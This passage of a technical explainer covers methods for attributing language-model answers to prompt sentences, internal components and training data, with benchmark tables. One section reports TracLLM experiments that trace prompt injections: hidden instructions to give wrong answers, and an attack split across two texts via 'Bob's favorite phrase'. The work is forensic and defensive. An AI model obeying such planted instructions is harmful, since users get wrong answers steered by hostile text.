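Software that serves language models normally saves the intermediate results for text it has already processed. Masking makes most of these saved results unusable. The results for each token depend on all the text before it, so deleting sentence 3 changes them for sentence 4 and everything after it, including the question and the answer. Only the results for sentences 1 and 2 can be reused. If the script removes one sentence at a time, it can still reuse the results for about half of the agreement on average.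 With random masks, the first sentence is kept half the time, the first two are both kept a quarter of the time, and so on, so the script can reuse the results for an average of only one of the 40 sentences. Results for fixed instructions placed before the agreement remain reusable. Replacing deleted sentences with filler text doesn't help, because the filler also changes the later results.

Smaller units give more precise scores but usually need more runs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly scored sentences, and the average context had between 32 and 166 of them, depending on the dataset. When they scored single words instead, the surrogate predicted the effects of masks less well. They suggest that an answer may depend on many words at once, and that words depend on each other more than sentences do. Sentences can also depend on each other. If the agreement has "The landlord lives abroad.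 The tenant lives on site. They must arrange repairs", deleting the middle sentence makes the landlord responsible for repairs. Scoring paragraphs or whole documents avoids most of these changes in meaning, but the reader then has to find the relevant sentence.

### Why a few dozen runs can be enough

An ordinary regression with 40 scores and a constant needs at least 41 runs. ContextCite gets by with 32, even for longer contexts, by assuming that most scores are zero. It fits the surrogate with LASSO, a regression that minimises

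Σ (y − b − Σ wᵢmᵢ)² + λ Σ |wᵢ|,

where the first sum runs over the masks, mᵢ is 1 if the mask keeps unit i and 0 otherwise, and y is the log-odds of the answer. The penalty λ pushes small coefficients to exactly zero. If k of the d units matter, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to k log d.

The growth is this slow because each yes-or-no answer can rule out about half of the remaining possibilities. As a rough count, there are 9,880 ways to choose three sentences out of 40, so identifying the right three takes about 13 answers. Identifying the right three tokens out of 1,000 takes about 27, so 25 times as many units require only about twice as many answers. The actual numbers are higher because real runs are noisy and the effects differ in size.

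Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B and the smaller Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of two question-answering datasets and one news summarization dataset. They measured how far the answer's log-probability fell when they deleted the top-scoring sentences, and how well the scores ranked new random masks by their effect. With 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat removing sentences one at a time, attention weights, gradients and text similarity on both measures, and using 64 to 256 masks could improve its results further. A smaller test on Llama-3-70B gave similar results. In one example, 32 masks were enough for a context of 98 sentences because two of those sentences accounted for most of the answer.

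These scores are not Shapley values. An additive regression without the penalty estimates Banzhaf values when the masks keep each unit half the time.

### When parts of the prompt interact

An additive surrogate can't represent the effect of a fact that matters only in combination with another. R² is a common measure of how much this limits the surrogate's accuracy. It is 1 if the surrogate perfectly predicts the model's output for every mask and 0 if it does no better than always predicting the average. In the earlier example where sentences A and B repeat each other, the best additive surrogate has an R² of 0.67 over all masks, and the interaction between A and B accounts for the remaining third of the variance.

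*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) looks for a small number of such interactions among n units, where n can be 1,000 or more. It writes the value function as a sum of 2ⁿ terms, one for every possible set of units, and assumes that only a few are large. Each term has the same size for every mask, and its sign depends on whether the mask keeps an even or an odd number of the set's members.

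To find the large terms, SPEX uses masks with an algebraic pattern that sorts all the terms into 256 bins and reveals only the total of each bin. If a bin contains only one large term, its total is close to that term. SPEX then shifts the masks in a planned way, which flips the term's sign or not depending on which units belong to its set. The sequence of signs encodes the set's members in an error-correcting code of the kind used in telecommunications, so SPEX can still identify the set if a few signs are wrong. The whole procedure takes roughly 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂ n runs.

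That comes to 27,648 runs for 40 sentences (18 minutes in the running example) and 43,008 runs for 1,000 tokens (29 minutes). The table gives the average R² that Kang and colleagues measured on 10,000 new masks per example. HotpotQA questions require facts from several articles, and DROP questions require counting or arithmetic over a paragraph. Llama-3.2-3B answered both sets of questions, and DistilBERT, a small classifier, rated the movie reviews.

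| Task | Units | Runs | SPEX | Best additive fit | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 64–127 words | 28,000–31,000 | 0.87 | 0.66 | −1.17 |
| Movie reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | about 43,000 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 28,000–31,000 | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |
| DROP | 128–255 words | 31,000–35,000 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 39,000–43,000 | 0.55 | 0.48 | −0.23 |

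KernelSHAP's poor results are partly due to how Shapley values are defined. They have to satisfy the efficiency axiom, which can make them bad at predicting the output when half the prompt is removed. In the example with A and B, the exact Shapley values have an R² of only 0.33. The comparison with the additive fit is more informative. On HotpotQA, the task most like reading a contract, modelling interactions raised R² from the additive fit's 0.53 to 0.63, which still left more than a third of the variation unexplained. Few people would run the model 28,000 times for that improvement unless they wanted to know which facts the model had combined. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found was between exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary.

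Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) ran SPEX on a sentiment task and an image-captioning task and found that large interactions usually came with large terms for their subsets. If three units mattered together, pairs of them and single units tended to matter too. *ProxySPEX* uses this further regularity to reduce the number of runs. It fits gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, to the results of random masks, because such trees are good at learning functions of this type. It then reads the interactions off the trees, which takes no further runs of the language model.

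On those two tasks, ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many runs as SPEX to reach the same R². It was only about three times faster for the sentiment classifier and five times faster for the captioning model, because fitting the trees also takes time. Both models are small, and the speedup should approach tenfold when each run takes longer. Butler and colleagues also tested HotpotQA and DROP on 8B Llama models. Across all four tasks, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO on average, and it kept improving with more masks after LASSO had levelled off.

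They used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n masks. For 40 sentences, this is 430 to 1,700 runs, or 17 to 68 seconds. For 1,000 tokens, it is 20,000 to 80,000 runs, and the upper end is more than SPEX would use.

A closed formula also gives Shapley values for the trees, but these describe the trees rather than the model. ProxySPEX doesn't correct for the difference, as Witter and colleagues' regression-adjusted estimator does, so any error in the trees' fit remains in the scores. Butler and colleagues' simulations confirm that the trees do worse when a group of inputs has a large interaction but its subsets do not. Double negatives come close to this pattern. In "never fails to impress", deleting either "never" or "fails" reverses the meaning and deleting both restores it, so neither word has much effect on average.

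### Searching by groups

Someone investigating a wrong answer may need only the few passages that caused it. To find the top K passages, *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) divides the context into somewhat more than K groups, scores each group, keeps the best K, splits those in half and repeats until every group is a single passage. It scores groups mainly by permutation sampling, combined with two simpler scores. It averages only the largest 20% of each group's marginal contributions, so the results are no longer Shapley values.

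For an 18,400-word story split into 100-word passages, with K = 5 and 20 orders per round, the permutation part takes about 1,200 runs instead of 3,700. The prompts in later rounds are also shorter because they omit the discarded text.

Wang and colleagues chose five random places in long documents, hid an instruction to give a wrong answer at each, and tried to find the affected passages. They used Llama-3.1-8B on a server with four A100 GPUs. Precision is the share of the five reported passages that contained part of an instruction. MuSiQue consists of Wikipedia paragraphs and NarrativeQA of stories.

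| Method | MuSiQue: precision | MuSiQue: time | NarrativeQA: precision | NarrativeQA: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one passage at a time | 0.17 | 192 s | 0.21 | 464 s |
| ContextCite, 500 masks | 0.72 | 411 s | 0.78 | 648 s |
| Permutation sampling, 5 orders | 0.68 | 456 s | 0.71 | 1,043 s |
| Permutation sampling, 20 orders | 0.95 | 1,876 s | 0.93 | 4,280 s |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 s | 0.96 | 645 s |
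| Keeping one passage at a time | 0.94 | 4 s | 0.95 | 5 s |

TracLLM was as precise as 20 full orders in less than a quarter of the time, and 18 times faster on a context of 40,000 words. But running the model on each passage alone (last row of the table) was equally precise and about 100 times faster, because all those short runs together process little more text than one pass over the document.

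Scoring each passage alone works here because each copy of the instruction is enough to produce the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues also split an attack across two texts, one defining "Bob's favorite phrase" and the other containing an instruction to output it. On GPT-4o-mini, scoring passages alone then found only 14% of the malicious texts, while TracLLM found 95%. Contracts often contain pairs like this, such as a clause requiring "the Occupier" to pay for repairs and a definition of that term. This scoring takes seconds, so it makes sense to try it first and move on to masks or groups if no single passage produces the answer.

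### Training a network to predict the scores

If many prompts need explaining, a second network can learn to produce the scores directly. FastSHAP trains this explainer on KernelSHAP's regression error, averaged over many inputs and random masks, and then shifts its outputs so they add up to the right total. ViT Shapley applies the same idea to image classifiers. Training the explainer still requires masked runs, but each explanation afterwards takes only about one pass of the explainer.

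*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends this to models that read both images and text. Its explainer, Seq2SHAP, uses the model's internal activations to score each question token and image region. An explanation took 0.13 seconds, compared with 23.37 seconds for KernelSHAP with 1,500 runs. Training the explainer required more than 9,000 examples with 512 masked runs each, or at least 4.6 million runs. At the speed measured for KernelSHAP, those runs would take about 20 hours on one chip, so the explainer saves time overall after roughly 3,000 explanations.

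This break-even point assumes that the alternative is 1,500 runs. KernelSHAP with 200 runs took 3.3 seconds and agreed with the 1,500-run reference slightly better than Seq2SHAP did (correlations of 0.994 and 0.989 on one benchmark). Compared with that, Seq2SHAP needs more than 22,000 explanations to break even. The correlations also compare only one number per example, the model's reliance on text, so they are weak evidence of how accurate individual token scores are. The tests covered only yes-or-no and true-or-false questions about small images, and a different model would need a new explainer.

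*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids masked runs by explaining a stand-in for the model. The method stores every token of the context with a numerical representation of the words before it. To explain a token in the answer, it finds the stored positions with the most similar preceding words and uses them to vote on the next token. Computing exact Shapley values for this voting scheme takes on the order of N² operations for N tokens. The method was 11% to 23% more accurate than earlier ones on two attribution benchmarks. Its scores show which parts of the context could have supplied the word. If the model produced the answer from its training without using the agreement, the stand-in would still attribute the answer to the matching clause.

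### Closed models and long outputs

The one-pass procedure needs a model that can score text supplied by the analyst. Some commercial interfaces return no probabilities. An interface that returns them only for newly generated tokens can handle a one-word answer but not a fixed paragraph. Kang and colleagues explained a GPT-4o mini answer by comparing the log-probabilities of "True" and "False", and many questions can be rephrased to allow this. Otherwise the analyst has to generate a new answer for every mask and compare it with the original. Wang and colleagues did this with BLEU, which measures overlapping words and phrases, and it worked for the planted phrases in their tests. TokenSHAP, a sampling method for Shapley values, also relies on text similarity. Such measures are riskier for a contract, where "the tenant must pay" and "the tenant must not pay" overlap almost completely.

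When users pay per call, each run adds to the bill. At an assumed price of $1 per million input tokens, 32 half-length masks of the 1,000-token prompt cost less than two cents, 1,700 full-length runs for ProxySPEX cost $1.70, and SPEX costs $28. With the same number of units, a prompt 25 times as long would make each method cost 25 times as much. Discounts for repeated prompts save little if they apply only to an unchanged beginning.

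When a model reasons at length before answering, the reasoning can hide which part of the prompt the answer came from. Suppose the model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning about the agreement and then answers "the tenant". If the script keeps the reasoning fixed, the answer follows from it, and deleting the clause from the agreement changes almost nothing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a small case of this, in which the statement "He is 34 years old" follows "He was born in 1990" and may get no source in the context, although its source is the birth date.

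One remedy is to generate the reasoning again for every mask, which is slow and adds random variation between runs. Another is to work in two stages, first attributing the answer to sentences of the reasoning and then attributing those sentences to the agreement. A scoring pass over 11,000 tokens takes about 0.6 seconds in the running example, so 32 masks of the agreement take 19 seconds and provide data for every sentence of the reasoning. The two stages are hard to combine because a sentence early in the reasoning affects the answer partly through later sentences, and a script that holds the later sentences fixed measures only the early sentence's direct effect.

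### Signs of a misleading attribution

Redundant evidence is the easiest problem to miss. Suppose five documents state the same fact and any one of them is enough for the answer. Each document scores 0 when removed alone, 1/16 in an additive fit to random masks, and 1/5 by Shapley value. Each mask has a 1 in 32 chance of removing all five, so with 32 masks there is a 36% chance that none does, and the fit then shows no effect. This probably explains much of ContextCite's trouble with five copies of an instruction. When each context contained only one planted attack, in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' own test on Llama-3-8B, ContextCite ranked the attack first in 90 of 91 cases.

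A simple way to check an attribution is to delete the top-scoring units and run the model once more. If the answer remains likely, either other text in the prompt supports it or the model learned it in training. Running the model without any context distinguishes the two cases. Wang and colleagues repeat their search on the remaining text until the answer changes. With ten planted instructions and K = 5, this took 2.1 searches on average.

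Grouping sentences can also make the search miss a relevant one. If "the tenant pays for repairs" shares a group with "the landlord pays for structural repairs", their effects may cancel, and a search that discards the group misses both. Wang and colleagues prove that TracLLM with Shapley scores finds the right passages if the answer requires all of them or if any one is sufficient, provided that K is large enough. The proof doesn't cover passages that contradict the answer. Repeating the search with the group boundaries moved by a few sentences would separate many conflicting pairs.

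The most direct warning sign for a surrogate is a poor fit to masks that weren't used to fit it. Running ten extra masks takes 0.4 seconds and is enough to catch a bad failure. If the error on new masks keeps falling as the number of runs grows, more runs will improve the fit. If the error levels off at a high value, more runs won't help, and the analyst has to model interactions or merge the sentences that depend on each other.

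## Replacing removals with gradients

Sampling reduces the number of removals, but every mask or subset still takes its own run of the model. A gradient can estimate all the single removals from one run. Inside a language model each token is a list of numbers, its embedding. Let x be one token's embedding and g the gradient of the output v with respect to x. If x changes by δ, then

v(x + δ) − v(x) ≈ g · δ,

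where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. This is a first-order estimate, which treats v as a straight line around the current input. One backward pass computes g for every token, so scoring another token only takes one more short multiplication.

If removing a token means setting its embedding to zero, then δ is −x and the output falls by about g · x, a score known as gradient times input. If the script instead replaces tokens with filler, δ is the filler's embedding minus the original. A sentence's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. In the running example, computing the gradient takes 0.08 seconds, compared with 40 seconds for removing 1,000 tokens one at a time. The gradient can't estimate the effect of deleting text outright, because deletion moves every later token to a new position.

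The straight-line estimate can be badly wrong. The function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so the estimated effect of moving x to 0 is 0 × (−2) = 0, but the output falls from 1 to 0.

Language models have flat regions like this too. If the model gives "the tenant" a probability of 0.999, the slope of the log-probability with respect to the answer's raw score is 1 − 0.999 = 0.001, and every gradient further back shrinks by the same factor. Using the log-odds as v avoids this flattening, since their slope with respect to the raw score is 1, but it doesn't help with flat regions inside the network.

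### Averaging gradients along a path

Integrated gradients deals with flat regions by measuring the slope at many points between a baseline x₀, such as a blank input, and the real input x. The score is

(x − x₀) · (average gradient on the straight line from x₀ to x).

For f, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. The average is 1/2, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the correct change. Four evenly spaced points are enough here, because the slopes at 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75 are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which also average 1/2.

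The same function describes the two sentences that repeat each other, A and B. If x is the number present, f(x) is 1 when at least one is. Both the plain gradient and single removals give each sentence a score of 0. Integrated gradients brings in A and B together, so each has a slope of 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Each scores 1/2, which is also its Shapley value. The two methods don't always agree, because integrated gradients follows a single path while the Shapley value averages over all orders of adding the sentences. Also, halfway along that path, the model's input is embeddings at half strength, which match no real text.

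With enough steps, the scores add up to v(x) − v(x₀), so the analyst can check their sum. If the output differs by 0.7 between the baseline and the real prompt but the scores add up to 0.6, the path needs more steps.

Each step of integrated gradients takes 0.08 seconds in the running example, so 50 steps take 4 seconds. Removing the 40 sentences one at a time takes less than half as long, so integrated gradients saves no time on a short list of sentences unless redundancy is a concern. For 1,000 tokens, integrated gradients takes a tenth as long as removing the tokens one at a time and a thousandth as long as estimating Shapley values from 100 random orders.

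### Memory for the backward pass

Gradients also take more memory than removals, because the script has to keep the activations from the forward pass. The activations take about 5 GB per 1,000 tokens and the parameters take 16 GB, so an 80 GB chip is full at around 12,000 tokens. Leaving weight gradients switched on takes another 16 GB.

The usual remedy is checkpointing, which stores only the input of each layer and recomputes the other activations when the backward pass reaches that layer. The inputs take about 0.26 GB per 1,000 tokens and the layer being processed takes another 0.16 GB, so a prompt of 12,000 tokens needs about 5 GB instead of 63 GB. The model has to do the forward computation twice, which raises the time for the 1,000-token prompt from 0.08 to 0.12 seconds. Integrated gradients needs no more memory than a single gradient if the steps run one after another.

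### Patching internal components

The first-order estimate works just as well for activations inside the network. In activation patching, the contrasting prompt could be the same agreement with "landlord" instead of "tenant" in the repairs clause, and every component needs its own run on every prompt. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neurons in a 70B model, with each neuron counted once at each of 1,024 token positions. Patching them all would take about 31 years on the chip assumed here.

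Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all these effects at once. It runs the model forward on both prompts and backward on the original one. For each component, δ is the difference between its two activations, and the estimate is again g · δ. In the running example this takes 0.12 seconds regardless of the number of components, while exact patching takes 41 seconds for all the heads and five hours for the neurons.

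The accuracy depends on the type of component. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured a median error of 4% for attention heads in the small model Pythia-410M. The error was 45% for the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. For neurons, it was 35% when they patched the input and 4% when they patched the output. Both patches have the same real effect on the model, so analysts should use the output when scoring neurons. The error tends to be higher for larger components because patching them changes more of the network at once.

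### What attribution patching misses

Kramár and colleagues use the estimates as a filter, then patch only the highest-scoring components exactly. This corrects any that scored too high, but components that scored too low are never checked. The paper describes two common causes of these underestimates.

A first-order estimate can be far too small when attention is saturated. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each token it can attend to, and turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1. When one key has nearly all the weight, small changes to its score hardly affect that weight. Suppose a patch lowers a key's score, relative to the others, from 6 to −2. Its weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.878. The slope at 6 is 0.0025, so the first-order estimate of the change is 0.0025 × (−8) = −0.020, about 45 times too small.

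The remedy is to compute the new attention weights exactly and use gradients only from there on. Doing this separately for every key would take work proportional to T³ for T tokens. Kramár and colleagues reduce this to T² because patching one key leaves the proportions among the other weights unchanged. Applying the remedy to all keys and queries takes less compute than two forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate becomes 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

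The second fix, GradDrop, runs the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer. It then averages the absolute values of the estimates, with a small adjustment because blocking a component's own layer always gives 0. In the example, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 1.00. In a model with 32 layers, averaging raises the estimate from 0.01 to about 0.04, which may be enough to select the component for exact patching.

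AtP* is attribution patching with both fixes. It would take about 1.5 seconds per prompt in the running example, nearly all of it for GradDrop. Kramár and colleagues tested both versions on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Plain attribution patching found the most important components with fewer runs than the sampling and grouping methods they compared it with, and AtP* missed fewer of those components than plain attribution patching did. Cancellation tends to vary from prompt to prompt, so GradDrop helps less when the analyst averages over many prompts. For such averages, Kramár and colleagues recommend only the attention fix for attention components and no fix for neurons.

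Kramár and colleagues also compute a statistical bound on what the filter could still have missed. They set aside the 1,024 highest-scoring components and patch random subsets of the rest. For each remaining component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average effect of those that don't. The bound is the smallest effect that a statistical test can rule out for every remaining component, and they report it at 90%, 99% and 99.9% confidence.

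In the running example, suppose each subset includes 3% of the neuron positions and the subsets' effects have a standard deviation of 0.1. Running 10,000 subsets takes about seven minutes. Around 300 of them contain any given neuron, so the difference between its two averages has a standard error of about 0.006. With 459 million neuron positions, the largest difference would be about six standard errors by chance alone. If no missed component has a large effect, the bound is about 0.043 at 90% confidence, 0.049 at 99% and 0.053 at 99.9%. Halving the bound would take four times as many runs. The method also assumes that the effects of a subset's components roughly add up.

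### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang looked for the source of the error in attribution patching more generally. The true effect of a patch is

g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + a remainder,

where H is, in this case, the Hessian of the output with respect to the component's activation. The middle term describes how the slope changes along the patch. A natural guess is that this curvature comes from the component itself, for example from a neuron's activation function. But the curvature of the whole network downstream was 2 to 66 times larger than the local curvature, and the two had almost no correlation (0.04). Corrections based on local curvature left errors above 750%, which is worse than not correcting at all.

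A Hessian-vector product, Hδ, gives the middle term without forming H. Computing it as well raised the time per prompt from 3.1 to 8.9 seconds on a model with 2.8 billion parameters. Zhang and Wang also use the term to judge the estimate, through the reliability score

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |g · δ|.

A score near 0 means that curvature hardly matters, and a score near 1 means that it could double the estimate or cancel it. They combine these tools in a procedure called Screen-Flag-Fix:

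1. Estimate every component's effect with attribution patching.
2. Flag the components with a reliability score above a threshold, usually between 0.1 and 0.3.
3. Add the second-order correction to the flagged components only.

For the saturated attention weight, the first-order term is −0.020 and the second-order term is −0.079, so R is about 4 and the procedure flags the weight. The corrected estimate is −0.098, still far from the true −0.878. Zhang and Wang handle large patches by splitting them into several steps and applying the correction at each one. With five steps, the estimate is −0.92, within 5% of the true value. The function f at x = 2 is harder still because both terms are 0, but the procedure flags it by a convention that covers any component whose first-order estimate is exactly 0.

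The table gives errors for the five attention heads with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects. The name prompts are sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The year prompts require a later year than the one given, and the fact prompts require simple facts.

| Model and prompts | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
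|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | Not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, years | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% | Not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | Not run |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | Not run |

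On Pythia-410M, the patches were so large that the one-step correction overshot and doubled the error. No method helped much on the fact prompts. Integrated gradients should reach the exact effect given enough steps, but its error on Gemma-2-2B was still 41%, so something besides curvature probably contributes to the disagreement there.

Better estimates can change which heads a study reports. In GPT-2, one head had the seventh-largest real effect on the name prompts, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. Its reliability score was 1.32, and the correction moved it to 12th. The score produces many false alarms. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those were that far off.

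The savings from flagging are less clear. On GPT-2, correcting only the heads with a score of at least 0.1 gave 97% of the improvement for 28% of the compute. But computing the score takes the same Hessian-vector product as the one-step correction, so scoring every head also produces every correction. Flagging seems to save compute only if the next step takes more work, such as a five-step correction or an exact patch.

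Zhang and Wang argue that their correction is the only second-order method practical for models of 8 billion parameters or more. They estimate that integrated gradients, moving one head at a time, would take about 25 GPU-days per task on Llama-3.1-8B, because ten steps for each of 1,024 heads require 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Their one-step correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours. Integrated gradients can also move all the components together, which needs only ten passes in total, but the scores then mix each component's effect with its interactions.

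For attention heads, exact patching is the more relevant comparison. In the running example, the 10,240 gradients take 14 minutes per prompt, while patching all 1,024 heads exactly takes 41 seconds. A Hessian-vector product for one head takes longer than the single forward pass that gives the head's exact effect. The correction can save compute only if one product serves many components at once, and then interactions between them become a problem again. In a later test on the 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B, a head's combined interactions with the others were typically 77 times as large as its own curvature.

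### Correcting with a few exact patches

That test comes from Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, which takes a different approach to the same errors. Their method, Guided-AP, relies on the fact that the errors within one prompt tend to have the same sign. A few exact patches therefore reveal roughly how far off the other estimates are. For each layer, the method works as follows:

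1. Estimate the effects of all neurons with attribution patching.
2. Divide the neurons into eight groups by the size of the estimate, and patch 64 neurons drawn equally from the groups.
3. Take the median error of those 64 estimates and add it to the estimate of every neuron without an exact patch.
4. Use another 192 exact patches on the neurons with the largest estimates.

The 64 neurons have to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues calculated the shift from the neurons with the largest estimates instead, the error increased in eight of nine settings.

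Guided-AP had less error than spending the same amount of time patching only the neurons with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, error was 17% lower on name prompts, 20% lower on subject-verb agreement and 26% lower on facts. The reductions were 11% to 24% on Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% on Qwen3-32B, where 256 patches cover only 1% of a layer's neurons. Part of the improvement may depend on numerical precision, since the 17% reduction on Gemma-2-9B name prompts fell to 10% when error was measured against a more precise calculation of the output.

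The next table compares the methods on the name prompts for Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer. The error is the total absolute error divided by the total absolute effect, so it isn't comparable with the errors for the top five heads.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Patching the largest estimates exactly | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| AtP*, then patching the largest estimates | 1.29% | 3.5 |
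| One-step curvature correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Five-step curvature correction of 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169 |
| Integrated gradients for 256 neurons, eight steps | 1.31% | 147 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Patching every neuron exactly | 0% | 125 |

The five-step correction of 256 neurons took longer than patching the whole layer. On another model, one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact patches, partly because only the patches were batched. At least in this implementation, exact patches are the better use of compute.

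The correction does little for someone who only wants the ten most important neurons, since Guided-AP and the simpler method both found nearly all of them, and attribution patching was already within 2% on all three tasks. It helps more when the sizes of many small effects matter. To get the average error on name prompts below 1%, the simpler method needed 2,416 exact patches and 16.4 seconds per layer, while Guided-AP took 2.1 seconds. For subject-verb agreement, 32 patches and 0.4 seconds were enough without any correction. On facts, Guided-AP missed the 1% target.

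Guided-AP can also use errors measured on earlier prompts to correct estimates of each component's average effect over a large set of prompts. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact patches across 50 calibration prompts and calculated the average error for each attention head they patched. They then added these errors to the average estimates for 100 new prompts, with no further patching. On factual prompts, this reduced the error of the averages by 75% for Qwen3-8B and 79% for Qwen2.5-7B compared with uncorrected attribution patching, although the calibration covered only 13% to 18% of the heads.

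On other tasks, the correction increased the error by 52% for name prompts on Qwen2.5-7B and had no clear benefit for subject-verb agreement on either model. One likely reason is that the calibration patched heads on the prompts where their estimates were large, and the errors on those prompts may not be typical. An analyst can check for this by patching some heads exactly on a few new prompts and seeing whether the correction brings the estimates closer to the exact values.

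Calibration takes time, so it is only worthwhile in long analyses. From measured running times, Zhang and colleagues project that the correction of averages becomes worthwhile after about 500 to 2,700 prompts on the tasks where it helps. They also tried using the calibration to choose which 16 heads to patch exactly on each new prompt, which took between 1,900 and 24,000 prompts to become worthwhile, where it helped at all. For 100 prompts, it was always better to use the extra time to patch more heads exactly. In the running example, patching all 1,024 heads exactly on 100 prompts takes just over an hour, which leaves little reason to estimate their effects. There is more reason to estimate the effects of neurons, because patching them all exactly takes five hours per prompt.

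### Finding a whole circuit

All these methods score one component at a time. Researchers often want to find a circuit, a set of components that together produce some behavior, but the components' individual effects don't determine the circuit when the components interact. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard it is to find circuits in multi-layer perceptrons, the simple networks that also make up the feed-forward parts of transformers.

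In one version of the problem, the task is to find at most k neurons whose activations, when copied from a reference input, make the network give the reference output on every input in a given list. Adolfi and colleagues proved that deciding whether such a set exists is NP-complete, so every known exact algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. The problem remains hard when the network has few layers and k is small. Finding a set close to the smallest possible size is also hard under several standard definitions of approximation.

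A weaker version of the problem is easy to solve. It has no limit on size and requires only finding a set that works and one neuron essential to that set. Patching no neurons fails and patching all of them succeeds, so if neurons are added in any fixed order, at some point adding one more turns failure into success. The neurons added so far then form a working set, and the last one is essential to it. Binary search finds such a point among 459,000 neurons in 19 rounds, with one run per input in each round. Ordering the neurons by their attribution-patching estimates should often give a smaller set, but it may still contain many neurons that contribute nothing.

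The hardness results cover worst cases, and trained networks could in principle have structure that makes circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence so far is against this, because existing search methods often return circuits that are larger than necessary or that stop matching the model on new inputs.

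## Attributing to training data by retraining on subsets

Measuring a training example's leave-one-out effect means retraining the model without that example and comparing the outputs. In the running example, this takes 17 chip-hours for one disputed document, which is feasible, but about 1,950 chip-years for all one million examples. More queries add little compute, because each retrained model can score a new prompt in 0.04 seconds. But answering later queries requires keeping the models, and a million models of 16 GB take up 16 petabytes.

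### Noise between training runs

Even one retraining per example would not be enough, because training involves random choices, such as the initial parameters and the order of the examples. Two runs on the same data therefore produce different models, and the difference between them is often larger than the effect of a single example.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, tested this on image classifiers small enough to retrain without each training image in turn, using 150 handwritten digits or 500 CIFAR-10 photographs. For each removed image, they compared 50 models trained with it and 50 trained without it (five checkpoints from each of ten runs). A p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the image had no effect. When the initial parameters varied between runs, the average p-value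 was 0.33 for the digits and 0.69 for the photographs. When only the order of the examples varied, it was 0.025 for the digits and 0.49 for the photographs. The second setup is closer to fine-tuning, where every run starts from the same pretrained model. All four p-values are probably too low, because the test treats the 2,500 pairings of 50 models with 50 others as independent.

Single training examples do have effects, but detecting them takes many training runs. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) trained a network of about 34,000 parameters on a small dataset about concrete. They predicted the effect of leaving out each example by differentiating through the training run, then retrained to check. The predictions barely correlated with the results from individual retrained models, but the correlation approached 0.9 when they averaged over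 hundreds of seeds.

The same arithmetic applies to a large model. Suppose removing a document lowers the log-probability of an answer by 0.01, and the log-probability has a standard deviation of 0.1 across seeds. With R runs that include the document and R that exclude it, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.1 × √(2/R). Reducing that error to 0.005, half the size of the effect, takes 800 runs of each kind, or about 27,000 chip-hours for one document.

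Averaging over seeds describes what the training procedure tends to produce without the document. *MAGIC* (2025) distinguishes this from how one specific model would have changed, which is what someone investigating a deployed model usually wants to know. An average can also miss examples that make the results more or less variable. Mlodozeniec and colleagues ranked random subsets of the data by their effect on the mean output and by their effect on its variance. The top tenths of the two rankings shared 8% to 11% of their members, about what would be expected by chance.

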